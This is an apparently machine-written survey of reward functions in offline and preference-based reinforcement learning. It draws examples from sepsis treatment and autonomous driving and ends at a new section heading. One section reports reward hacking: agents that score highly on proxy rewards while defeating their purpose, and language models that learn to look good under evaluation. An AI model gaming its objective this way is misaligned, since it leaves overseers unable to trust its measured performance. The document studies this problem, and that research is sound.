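# Learning reward functions from preferences and from labelled data in offline reinforcement learning

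## Reinforcement learning from recorded data and the role of the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward at each step. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function defines what the agent should do, and the learning algorithm determines how to do it.

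Two obstacles keep reinforcement learning out of many places where it might help, and intensive care units present both. The agent normally learns by trying actions, which is dangerous when the action is a drug dose. Offline reinforcement learning addresses this by learning from records of past decisions instead. Someone also has to supply the reward function, which is hard when good results take many forms. Preference-based reinforcement learning addresses this problem by asking people which of two courses of events went better.

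### The sepsis example

Sepsis is organ failure caused by an abnormal response to infection. In septic shock, intravenous fluids no longer keep blood pressure up, so doctors add vasopressors, drugs that raise it by narrowing the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that over 40 per cent of patients with septic shock die in hospital and that the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still debated. Doctors make this choice every few hours, and its effects accumulate. Too much fluid early on can harm the organs later.

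Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, turned this into a reinforcement learning problem. They took 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, an anonymised database of intensive care records from Boston, and cut each stay into four-hour steps. The basic terms then have concrete meanings:

- The *state* $s_t$ describes the patient at step $t$. The dataset has 47 features, among them vital signs and laboratory results.
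- The *action* $a_t$ is the treatment over the next four hours. There are five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, with zero as the lowest level of each, so the agent has 25 actions to choose from.
- A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. Doctors have a policy too, though nobody has written it down.
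- A *trajectory* $\tau = (s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$ is the sequence of states and actions in one patient's stay, with up to 20 decisions. A *segment* is a short piece of one.
- The *reward function* $r(s,a)$ is zero at every step except the last, where it is positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died.
- The *return* $R(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$ is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory.

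The *value* of a policy, $V^{\pi}$, is its average return. Many algorithms multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Gottesman and colleagues give an example with rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and $\gamma = 0.95$. In their data 21 per cent of patients died, so the average final reward is 58. A stay lasts 13 steps on average, and $0.95^{13}$ is about 0.51, so the doctors' own policy has a value of roughly 30, which a new policy has to beat.

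The state must include everything that affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome, which is difficult. The AI Clinician, a system that suggests doses for sepsis patients, assigns each patient to one of 750 states at every step, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Gottesman and colleagues tried a coarser version with 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starting points, using the same patients and algorithm each time. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only about 26 per cent of treatment choices.

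### Learning without practice

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the agent observes the next state and the reward, the algorithm updates the policy, and the cycle repeats. Early policies perform badly because the agent learns which actions are poor by taking them. Levine and colleagues point out that clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient with even a fully trained policy, and that using a partly trained one is out of the question. In other fields, the main obstacle is cost. A program that learns to hold conversations needs live people to talk to, and a cooking robot needs experience of many kitchens.

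In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm receives a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, r_t)$ and has to find the best policy it can without interacting with the environment to collect more. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning. The policy that chose the recorded actions, which in the sepsis data is the doctors' policy, is called the *behaviour policy*, $\pi_\beta$.

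The aim is to do better than the doctors, which copying them would not achieve. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, chose reinforcement learning partly because medicine has no agreed standard of good sepsis treatment to copy, and partly because the method can, in principle, learn a good strategy from examples that are not themselves good. But a policy that improves on the doctors must sometimes choose a treatment they did not give, and the records contain no outcome for a treatment the patient never received.

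This is the problem of *distribution shift*. The algorithm fits its estimates to the situations that $\pi_\beta$ produced and then relies on them in the situations that $\pi$ produces. Levine and colleagues show how much damage this can do even when the records include the correct action for every state. Suppose a policy trained on such records errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of states like the recorded ones. A single mistake can lead to a state unlike any in the records, where the error rate $\epsilon$ no longer applies, and mistakes may then continue to the end. Over $H$ steps, the worst-case number of mistakes therefore grows with $H^2\epsilon$, compared with about $H\epsilon$ if every state resembled the recorded ones. With 20 steps and a 1 per cent error rate, that is 4 mistakes instead of 0.2, leaving constants aside. If the learner could run its own policy and obtain correct actions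 for the states it reached, the bound would fall to $H\epsilon$.

Many algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and then pick the action with the highest estimate. Where data are thin, some estimates are too high by chance, and picking the highest tends to select them. An agent that could interact with the environment would try the action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot. Google's *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that algorithms able in principle to learn from another policy's data generally succeed only when they can also interact with the environment.

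Gottesman and colleagues saw the consequences in their sepsis data. A standard algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, those with the highest scores on SOFA, a scale of organ failure, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway, so the estimates for aggressive treatment were low. The data had no comparable untreated patients whose outcomes could have lowered the estimate for not treating them. Raghu and colleagues' policy also differed from the doctors' decisions for very sick patients, those with SOFA scores above 15. They had very few data points in that range and cautioned against relying on the policy there.

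Whether a dataset can support a good policy depends on its *coverage*, meaning how well it includes the states and actions that such a policy would visit. Even a large dataset can have poor coverage. With 25 actions available at each of 13 steps, there are more than $10^{18}$ possible treatment sequences but only 19,275 patients. Clinicians also choose some actions far more often than others. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* finds that they avoid vasopressors about 85 per cent of the time, so the 20 actions that include one make up only the remaining 15 per cent of choices.

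Recorded data can be enough if they stay close to a good policy, even if they contain little about bad ones. The usual precaution is *pessimism*, which means scoring a policy by a low estimate of its value wherever the data leave that value uncertain. Pessimism would have lowered the score of withholding treatment, which was untested. But it cannot find a good treatment if no doctor in the records tried anything close to it.

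### Two frameworks and their combination

So far, each transition in $\mathcal{D}$ has included its reward $r_t$. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline reinforcement learning makes a strong assumption by requiring these reward labels. The main alternative, preference-based reinforcement learning, assumes no access to a reward function and learns one from comparisons, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in returns into a probability of being preferred. But, as they also observe, its algorithms typically need to interact with the environment.

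| Framework | Reward labels | Recorded trajectories | New interaction | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline reinforcement learning | Required | Required | None | None |
| Preference-based reinforcement learning | None | Not required | Usually required | Required |
| Offline preference-based reinforcement learning | None | Required | None | Required |

The interaction in the second row affects performance, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their method runs three processes side by side: the agent acts and improves its policy against a reward model, a person compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and the reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far. When they instead gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, performance suffered. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned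 to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. As the policy changed, the agent reached situations that the early comparisons had not covered, and there the reward model captured only part of the true reward. The researchers concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

An offline learner cannot follow that advice in its original form. People can still answer new questions, but the policy cannot generate new behaviour for them to judge. The combined problem therefore has two coverage requirements. For the trajectories that a good policy would produce, the records must show what treatments do, and the comparisons must show which results are better. The combination may still work despite the Pong result, because nothing kept that agent close to the clips in the comparisons, whereas pessimism can hold an offline policy closer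 to its data.

In the combined problem that Pace and colleagues define, the learner has a set of recorded trajectories without rewards, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{offline}}$, and can put queries to a person. Each query shows two trajectories, which may be recorded or simulated with a learned model of the environment. The answers form a second dataset, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$, of triples $(\tau_1, \tau_2, o)$, where $o$ is 1 if the person prefers $\tau_1$ and 0 otherwise. The goal is to find a policy whose value is within a chosen amount of the best possible, using as few queries as possible. Comparisons improve only the estimate of the reward. If the effects of a drug are unclear from the records, for example, the policy may fall short even when the true reward is known, and Pace and colleagues do not aim to reduce that part of the shortfall. They also note that learning from fixed records calls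 for caution, which conflicts with the exploration needed to choose informative queries.

Preference-based and offline reinforcement learning took their present form within a few years of each other. People had studied learning from ratings and rankings since at least 2011, but Christiano and colleagues brought the approach to deep neural networks in 2017, with human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions. Batch reinforcement learning dates from at least 2005, and a 2020 tutorial by Levine and colleagues helped to establish the name "offline reinforcement learning" and the deep learning version of the problem. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) presented the first method to learn both a neural-network reward and a policy from recorded data and pairwise comparisons, with no interaction at either stage. *Benchmarks and Algorithms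 for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) acknowledges a similar 2019 method by Castro and colleagues that learned rewards from ranked recordings, though they tested it only on problems with a finite number of states.

### Where the labels come from

A hospital database contains blood pressures, doses and dates of death, but no rewards. Before offline reinforcement learning, someone has to write a rule that converts the records into rewards or judge the trajectories directly. Training then optimises the policy for whatever that rule or judgement favours.

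Even a label as simple as survival has to be defined. Gottesman and colleagues counted deaths within 90 days of admission, while Raghu and colleagues counted deaths in hospital. A patient who went home and died a month later would count as a failure under the first definition but a success under the second. Both groups used data from MIMIC-III, but 21 per cent of patients died in the first cohort and 13 per cent in the second. The groups also selected their patients differently, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

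Rules that score each step involve many more choices. Raghu and colleagues gave +15 for survival and −15 for death, and at each step before the last they used

$$r = -0.025\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{SOFA unchanged and above } 0] \;-\; 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} \;-\; 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate}),$$

where $\Delta$ is the change since the previous step and lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Under this formula a one-unit rise in lactate costs about 1.5, as much as a jump of 12 points in SOFA, a scale that runs from 0 to 24. Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of coefficients and wanted the step rewards to stay small beside the final one. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it does not establish that the two changes are equally bad for a patient.

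Other researchers have chosen different rewards for sepsis. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a scale from −1, for death within the next 48 hours, to +0.8, when blood pressure, oxygen and lactate are all in a safe range. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its reward from SOFA, arguing that a score of organ function suits step-by-step decisions better than the final outcome alone. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) gives the case for rewarding only survival, which is simpler and leaves less room for design error, though the reward then comes so rarely that the algorithm needs more data and its estimates of a policy's value become noisier. In *medR* (2026), the reward still has to be designed, but a language model does it, prompted to write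 a formula that covers survival, confidence in the measurements and a penalty for higher doses.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) criticises survival labels for treating all survivors alike, whether a patient recovers fully or leaves hospital with lasting organ damage. It combines the two frameworks on real records. A language model reads each patient's discharge summary and grades the stay from 1 to 5, and the grades yield preferences between pairs of patients. A reward model trains on those preferences, and an offline algorithm uses it to train the policy. On a sample of 150 summaries, the language model agreed with three clinicians about as closely as the clinicians agreed with one another (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports using the grades in place of a doctor's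 reading of the summary, but it doesn't establish whether the summary is a fair account of the treatment.

The effect of poor reward labels depends on the data. Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in standard offline test problems with zero or with the dataset's average. When the recordings came only from experts, the trained policies often still performed at expert level, because many offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour. Performance dropped sharply when the recorded behaviour was random or came from many different tasks. The reward matters most when the data mixes good and bad decisions that the algorithm has to tell apart.

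## Why reward functions written by hand go wrong

To write a reward function by hand, a designer lists the outcomes that matter, finds a way to measure each one and combines the measurements into a single number. An algorithm then trains a policy on that number, and the designer watches how the policy behaves and revises the reward if something looks wrong. Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most studies use standard test problems with ready-made rewards, but that reward design becomes a major factor in success or failure when someone builds a system for real use.

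In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten of them closely, in most cases by writing to the authors. They also proposed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What to look for |
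|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for behaving in a certain way instead of for results |
| Preference ordering | Two trajectories that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other way |
| Risk tolerance | A higher risk of failure than people would accept |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that earns extra reward |
| Missing outcomes | Results that matter but have no term in the reward |
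| Redundant outcomes | Two terms that measure the same result |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward until a particular algorithm performs well |
| Incomplete description | A publication that omits the reward, discount factor, time step or conditions for ending a run |

### Listing and measuring the outcomes

Knox and colleagues list eight considerations for driving: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators would weigh these differently. Anything the designer leaves out has no effect on the reward, so a reward with a term for progress but none for comfort does not penalise harsh acceleration and braking. Official statistics such as miles per collision cover only two of the eight considerations.

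Medical rewards can also leave out important outcomes. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) trains a sepsis policy on a reward equal to minus the patient's next SOFA score, with no term for death. Every step with organ failure therefore adds a penalty, and if a trajectory ends when the patient dies, the penalties stop. With the paper's discount factor of 0.7, a patient who dies after three steps at a score of 15 has a return of about −33. A patient who recovers, with the score falling from 15 to zero one point at a time, has a lower return of about −39.

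A reward function written by hand can omit outcomes that matter only to some people. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on *proxy rewards*, stand-ins that are easier to measure or optimise than the true reward. In one simulation, the agent gave insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy was the medical risk from abnormal blood sugar. Larger neural networks lowered this risk by giving more insulin. At $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the larger networks' treatment cost more than it saved. It might suit a wealthy patient but not one who has to ration insulin.

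Even an obvious outcome can be hard to measure. The fraction of the route covered is a natural measure of a car's progress, but it gives a taxi that always stops halfway the same score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues strongly prefer the second taxi. Penalties for breaking the law come as fines, hours in court and time in prison, with no obvious conversion between them. Asking passengers to rate each ride would interrupt them and yield biased answers.

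Commercial systems often use rewards based on data they already log. The engineers of a recommender system may want to improve users' well-being, but they can observe only clicks and viewing time, which don't show whether a viewer later thinks the time was well spent. According to earlier research cited by Pan and colleagues, such proxies led YouTube to overemphasise watch time at the expense of user satisfaction and to recommend extreme political content.

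### Turning the measurements into one number

Designers usually write a reward function as a weighted sum of measurements, such as fuel use and injuries. To choose the weights, they have to decide how much fuel use is as bad as one injury. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every measurement in money, and found that some of the prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

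A simple comparison can reveal badly chosen weights. The review compared a car that stays parked with one that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination. The researchers could estimate both returns for nine of the ten publications they examined closely, and in seven of those nine the crash had the higher return. This can happen when the reward for the first half of the drive outweighs the penalty for the collision.

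A reward that ranks the two correctly may still allow too much risk. Suppose that a completed trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0 and a crash has a return of −90. Let $p$ be the probability of completing the trip. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$0 = 10p - 90(1-p),$$

which gives $p = 0.9$, or nine completed trips for every crash. On a 10 km route with the crash at the halfway point, that is $9 \times 10 + 5 = 95$ km per collision. Any policy that crashes less often than this scores better than leaving the car parked. With these numbers, each extra point of penalty adds one kilometre, so a standard of 100,000 km per collision would need a penalty of about 100,000, against a reward of 10 for arriving.

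None of the nine reward functions set a higher safety standard than the review's estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still be acceptable. Only one of the nine, which came from a racing video game, can be excused from real-world safety standards.

The practical argument for light crash penalties is that an untrained car crashes constantly, so a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but propose other remedies, such as starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty to its proper level as the driving improves.

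Clinical rewards involve a similar trade-off. Death is the outcome that matters most, but it is weak evidence about any single decision. As *medR* points out, a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care. Designers therefore add intermediate measurements to the reward and must choose how to weight them. In the sepsis formula of Raghu and colleagues, survival and death differ by 30 points of reward and one SOFA point is worth 0.125, so a life is worth 240 SOFA points. One version of the reward in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* puts a life at 80 SOFA points. The figure is 333 in *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury*. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* gives one kidney injury after surgery the same weight as about 17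 recorded states of low blood pressure.

These studies cover different patients, so their rates need not agree. But *medR* describes the choice of weights in this field as largely ad hoc, and later papers tend to reuse published weights. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), for example, uses Raghu and colleagues' 2017 coefficients unchanged and adds a penalty of 10 for breaking sepsis guidelines.

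It is hard to measure how much the choice of reward matters. Tan and colleagues trained the same offline algorithm on several rewards, including one based only on survival and one that added SOFA and lactate. They could not rank the resulting policies by return, because each reward defines return differently, so they tested whether patients did worse when their doctors departed further from a policy's recommendations. For both the survival-only policy and the one with SOFA and lactate, each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of death, after adjustment for how ill the patients were at the start. The extra terms therefore made little visible difference to this result. The comparison shows only an association, since patients who received unusual treatment may have been sicker in ways that the adjustment missed.

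### Rewarding the method as well as the result

When the real outcome comes late, designers often add rewards for behaviour that they expect to help, a practice called *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 driving publications, and arguably in two more. The added terms rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, not changing lanes or steering straight ahead. These are reasonable habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car ought to move away from a pedestrian. Of the eight shaped rewards that the reviewers examined closely, none was separated from the true reward, and only two publications acknowledged using shaping. According to one of these two, its cars failed to take the best path because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

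Reward functions written by hand also go wrong outside driving. *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* describes a care programme whose reward penalises emergency visits but also includes a bonus for choosing the intervention that matches the patient's main area of risk. A policy can earn that bonus even if the intervention doesn't help.

One form of shaping is safe. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a designer can choose any function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to score how promising each state is, and add $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step without changing which policy is best. The reason is that the added terms cancel along a trajectory:

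$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, the added rewards contribute only $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return, which the agent's actions cannot change because the starting state is already fixed. The agent still gets earlier feedback, because it is rewarded as soon as it steps into a more promising state.

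The lactate term in the sepsis formula, $-2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$, can reward a patient whose lactate rises and then returns to its old level. The tanh function limits the effect of large changes, which *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* defends as a way to keep intermediate rewards from outweighing survival. As a result, a sudden rise of three units lowers the total reward by 2.0, but each of three separate one-unit falls adds about 1.5. The patient gains about 2.6 overall, as much as from an improvement of 20 SOFA points, while a patient whose lactate never changed gains nothing.

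*medR* also builds its reward from differences in potential, but deliberately departs from the theorem. The theorem preserves whatever policy is best under the original reward, which for these patients would be survival alone, and *medR* argues that survival alone is the wrong target. It therefore uses the differences as the reward itself and subtracts a penalty for heavier treatment. This may be a better objective, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

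### Training the policy and watching it

Watching a trained policy exposes obvious faults, such as a car driving in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. It is less useful for finding faults in situations the designer did not think to test. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that designers make sure a reward works in the scenarios they have in mind, so an agent should treat it only as evidence of what they want. Scenarios that expose faults may look harmless. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a nearly empty road with two other vehicles exposed a fault that made the autonomous car crash.

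A fault in a reward function may also stay hidden until the agent becomes more capable. Pan and colleagues paired nine proxy rewards with true rewards in simulations of traffic, the response to COVID and insulin dosing, and in the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards. They mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but also tried longer training, finer control and better observations. Five of the nine proxies led to policies with low true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

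One of the sudden drops came in a simulation of cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Policies from small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the others slightly. Policies from larger networks stopped cars from merging, which raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway didn't slow down, but left the merging cars stuck on the slip road. A designer who had watched only the small networks would have missed this problem.

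This is called *reward hacking*, where the agent scores highly on the written reward in a way that defeats its purpose. It can happen even when the proxy isn't absurd. In most of the simulations, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated. Reward hacking also doesn't always happen. In Riverraid, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting also won more points as they improved, although some found a bug that kept the plane from moving.

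Since then, similar behaviour has appeared in much larger systems. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a language model's proxy score tracks real quality early in training, but later depends increasingly on superficial features. The model rarely fails outright, but learns to look good under evaluation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the documented cases have typically been benign. One remedy it surveys is to limit how strongly a system optimises its objective.

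### Revising by trial and error

When a policy behaves badly, designers usually change the reward and train again. All eight groups of authors who described their process to Knox and colleagues had done this, adjusting weights and swapping terms until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, and think this tuning may be why. But the tuning fits the reward to one algorithm, one length of training and one set of test situations. Other researchers would struggle to notice this, because only one of the ten publications reviewed fully described the problem its agent had to solve.

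In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then observed 30 participants from four American universities, who each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Seventeen were doctoral students, and all 30 had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth.

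The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise matches the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 per cent of the participants shaped the reward.

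In 53 per cent of cases, the policy with the highest return under the submitted reward did not do what the participant wanted when food and water were in opposite corners. One participant gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number seems sensible on its own, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 at almost every step instead of risking thirst on the way to the food. Most participants (83 per cent) judged the four situations one at a time like this, and only 30 per cent mentioned how the rewards would add up.

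Many participants also discarded better rewards than the ones they submitted. Among the 22 who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted, meaning that an earlier reward beat their final one by at least 20,000 hunger-free steps, out of a million training steps, on at least one of three standard algorithms. That threshold is low. The test also replaced the participants' own algorithms, so it measures whether a reward carries over to other methods, not whether it worked for its author. Some of the gaps were very large, though. One participant rejected a reward that produced 138,092 hunger-free steps with a standard algorithm for one that produced 1,031.

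Booth and colleagues found the same sensitivity without human designers. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07). This is a reason to be cautious about borrowing rewards, since the sepsis studies above use discount factors as far apart as 0.7 and 0.99.

### Rewards written by language models

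Language models can now do much of the work of writing reward functions. Eureka, published in 2024, gives a language model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and asks it for several reward functions in Python. It trains a policy on each one and keeps the reward whose policy performs the task best. The language model then receives statistics on how each term of that reward changed during training, and writes improved versions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round in which the model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that has to press a button. The policies trained on them had success rates from 0 to 89 per cent.

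Rewards produced this way typically far surpass those written by people, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, but a high score does not guarantee the intended behaviour. Two of its authors rated videos of trained policies. Nine of 67 policies for humanoid robots earned more than 75 per cent of the test problem's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In a patient-care simulation, a policy meant to scratch an itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Human ratings of whether the task was complete agreed well with the scores on simple manipulation tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly on the care tasks (0.36), where success depends on things a video does not show, such as force. The ratings come from only two people, but the force measurement does not depend on them.

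Systems that search over candidate reward functions usually need a simulator, because they judge each reward by the policy it produces. A search with five rounds of ten candidates uses 50 million simulator steps if each policy trains for a million. *medR* tries to avoid using a simulator by having a language model write several candidate rewards and selecting among them with three scores calculated from patient records. Rewards score higher if they are associated with survival and stable organ function, rely on recent measurements, and credit improvement at low doses.

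People still had to write those scores. The survival score, as printed, includes the share of steps at which SOFA is close to its value on admission, so a marked improvement lowers the score just as a marked decline does. The evaluation has a similar weakness. The sepsis policy scored −12.4, against −28.7 for a policy trained on a reward that GPT-5 wrote in one attempt, but both results rely on rewards from another language model, DeepSeek-R1. The two policies matched the doctors' choices for surviving patients about equally often, at 27.7 and 27.6 per cent.

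### The case for writing rewards by hand

The main advantage of a written formula is that people can inspect it. Simple arithmetic shows that one of the two sepsis formulas above can rank a death over a recovery, and that the other one rewards a spike in lactate. Both faults are easy to correct, the first by adding a term for death and the second by removing the tanh. A neural network trained on labels has no short formula to read, and its designer cannot repair it by changing one coefficient.

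Designers can also rely less on doubtful weights. The steroid study caps its SOFA term at 0.10 per step and its blood sugar term at 0.05, so that neither overrides the ±1 for survival or death. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets a safety limit of 8.5 mmol/L for lactate instead of including it in the weighted sum. A clinician who thinks that limit is too high can propose another.

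A hand-written reward may be enough when the outcome is easy to record. Knox and colleagues point out that rewards in money are common in stock trading and tax collection because money is the stated goal. In Hungry Thirsty, a simple count of the steps without hunger was the best of 107 rewards for two of the four algorithms tested.

Rewards learned from data also need checking. Knox and colleagues see no way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, and they recommend applying their checks to learned rewards too. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's.

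### Designing a reward without trying out the policy

Much of the work of designing a reward by hand depends on being able to train a policy, watch it and try again. With a fixed set of medical records, the designer can still train a policy but cannot see what it would do to a patient. *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning* acknowledges that reward design often takes trial and error, and follows earlier examples from healthcare instead. Such examples do not always transfer to new data. For instance, *medR* considered a published reward for patients on ventilators, but in its own data that reward gave feedback too rarely to train a policy well.

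A designer can still check a reward function by calculating the return of each recorded trajectory and seeing whether patients who recovered score higher than patients who died. One of the language-model systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* screens rewards this way, by testing whether they rank successful trajectories above failed ones. The designer can also look at which treatments the new policy recommends, and how often.

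The recorded trajectories show only what people did. Suppose a designer tests the average-speed reward on recordings of human drivers, who merge onto the motorway. Fast traffic and short commutes would usually go together, so the reward would appear to work. No recorded driver would stop on the slip road for good, so the designer would never see how well that behaviour scores. Pessimism might keep the algorithm from choosing such an unfamiliar policy, but the reward would still be flawed.

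## Learning a reward from data with numerical or success labels

A designer who cannot test a formula can instead ask people to judge some of the recordings. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their judgements and then assigns a reward to every unjudged step. An offline algorithm trains the policy on those rewards as usual. Recordings are often plentiful but judging them takes time, so this saves labour.

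The labels are either *per-step labels*, which each score one step, or *outcome labels*, each a single number or mark for a whole trajectory.

### Fitting the reward model

Suppose a robot arm puts a block in a box in three steps. A person scores its progress at each step or marks whether the task is complete. The table shows both kinds of label beside the predictions of a partly trained reward model.

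| | Reach | Grasp | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress score from a person | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Predicted score | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Success mark from a person | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted probability of success | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With progress scores $y_t$, the usual method is *regression*, which adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the squared error:

$$L_{\text{score}} = \sum_t \big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t) - y_t\big)^2.$$

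Here the loss is $0.01 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.10$. Most of it comes from the last step, so training mainly raises the prediction for placing the block. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) add a small penalty on large parameters to this loss in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

With success marks, the model outputs a probability $p_\theta$ and training reduces the *cross-entropy*:

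$$L_{\text{success}} = -\sum_t \big[y_t \log p_\theta(s_t) + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_\theta(s_t))\big].$$

The three steps contribute 0.11, 0.22 and 0.51, for a total of 0.84. Confident mistakes contribute far more. If the model had given the completed task a probability of 0.01, that step alone would have contributed 4.6.

An outcome label $Y$ gives only a total. The model still predicts a reward for each step, but training compares the sum with the label:

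$$L_{\text{outcome}} = \Big(Y - \sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2.$$

If the person reports only the total of 1.7, the loss is the squared difference between that and the predicted total of 1.5, which is 0.04. Predictions of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 would have the same loss, although they rate reaching for the block above placing it. Other trajectories help to rule out such predictions. Suppose in a second recording the arm reaches and grasps in the same way but drops the block outside the box, for a total of 0.7. To fit both totals exactly, the model must rate placing the block 1.0 higher than dropping it. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, fit rewards this way and prove that having only totals worsens the best possible guarantee by a factor equal to the number of steps. In the sepsis data, the model would have to divide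 one survival label among about 13 treatment decisions.

### Sketching progress over a video

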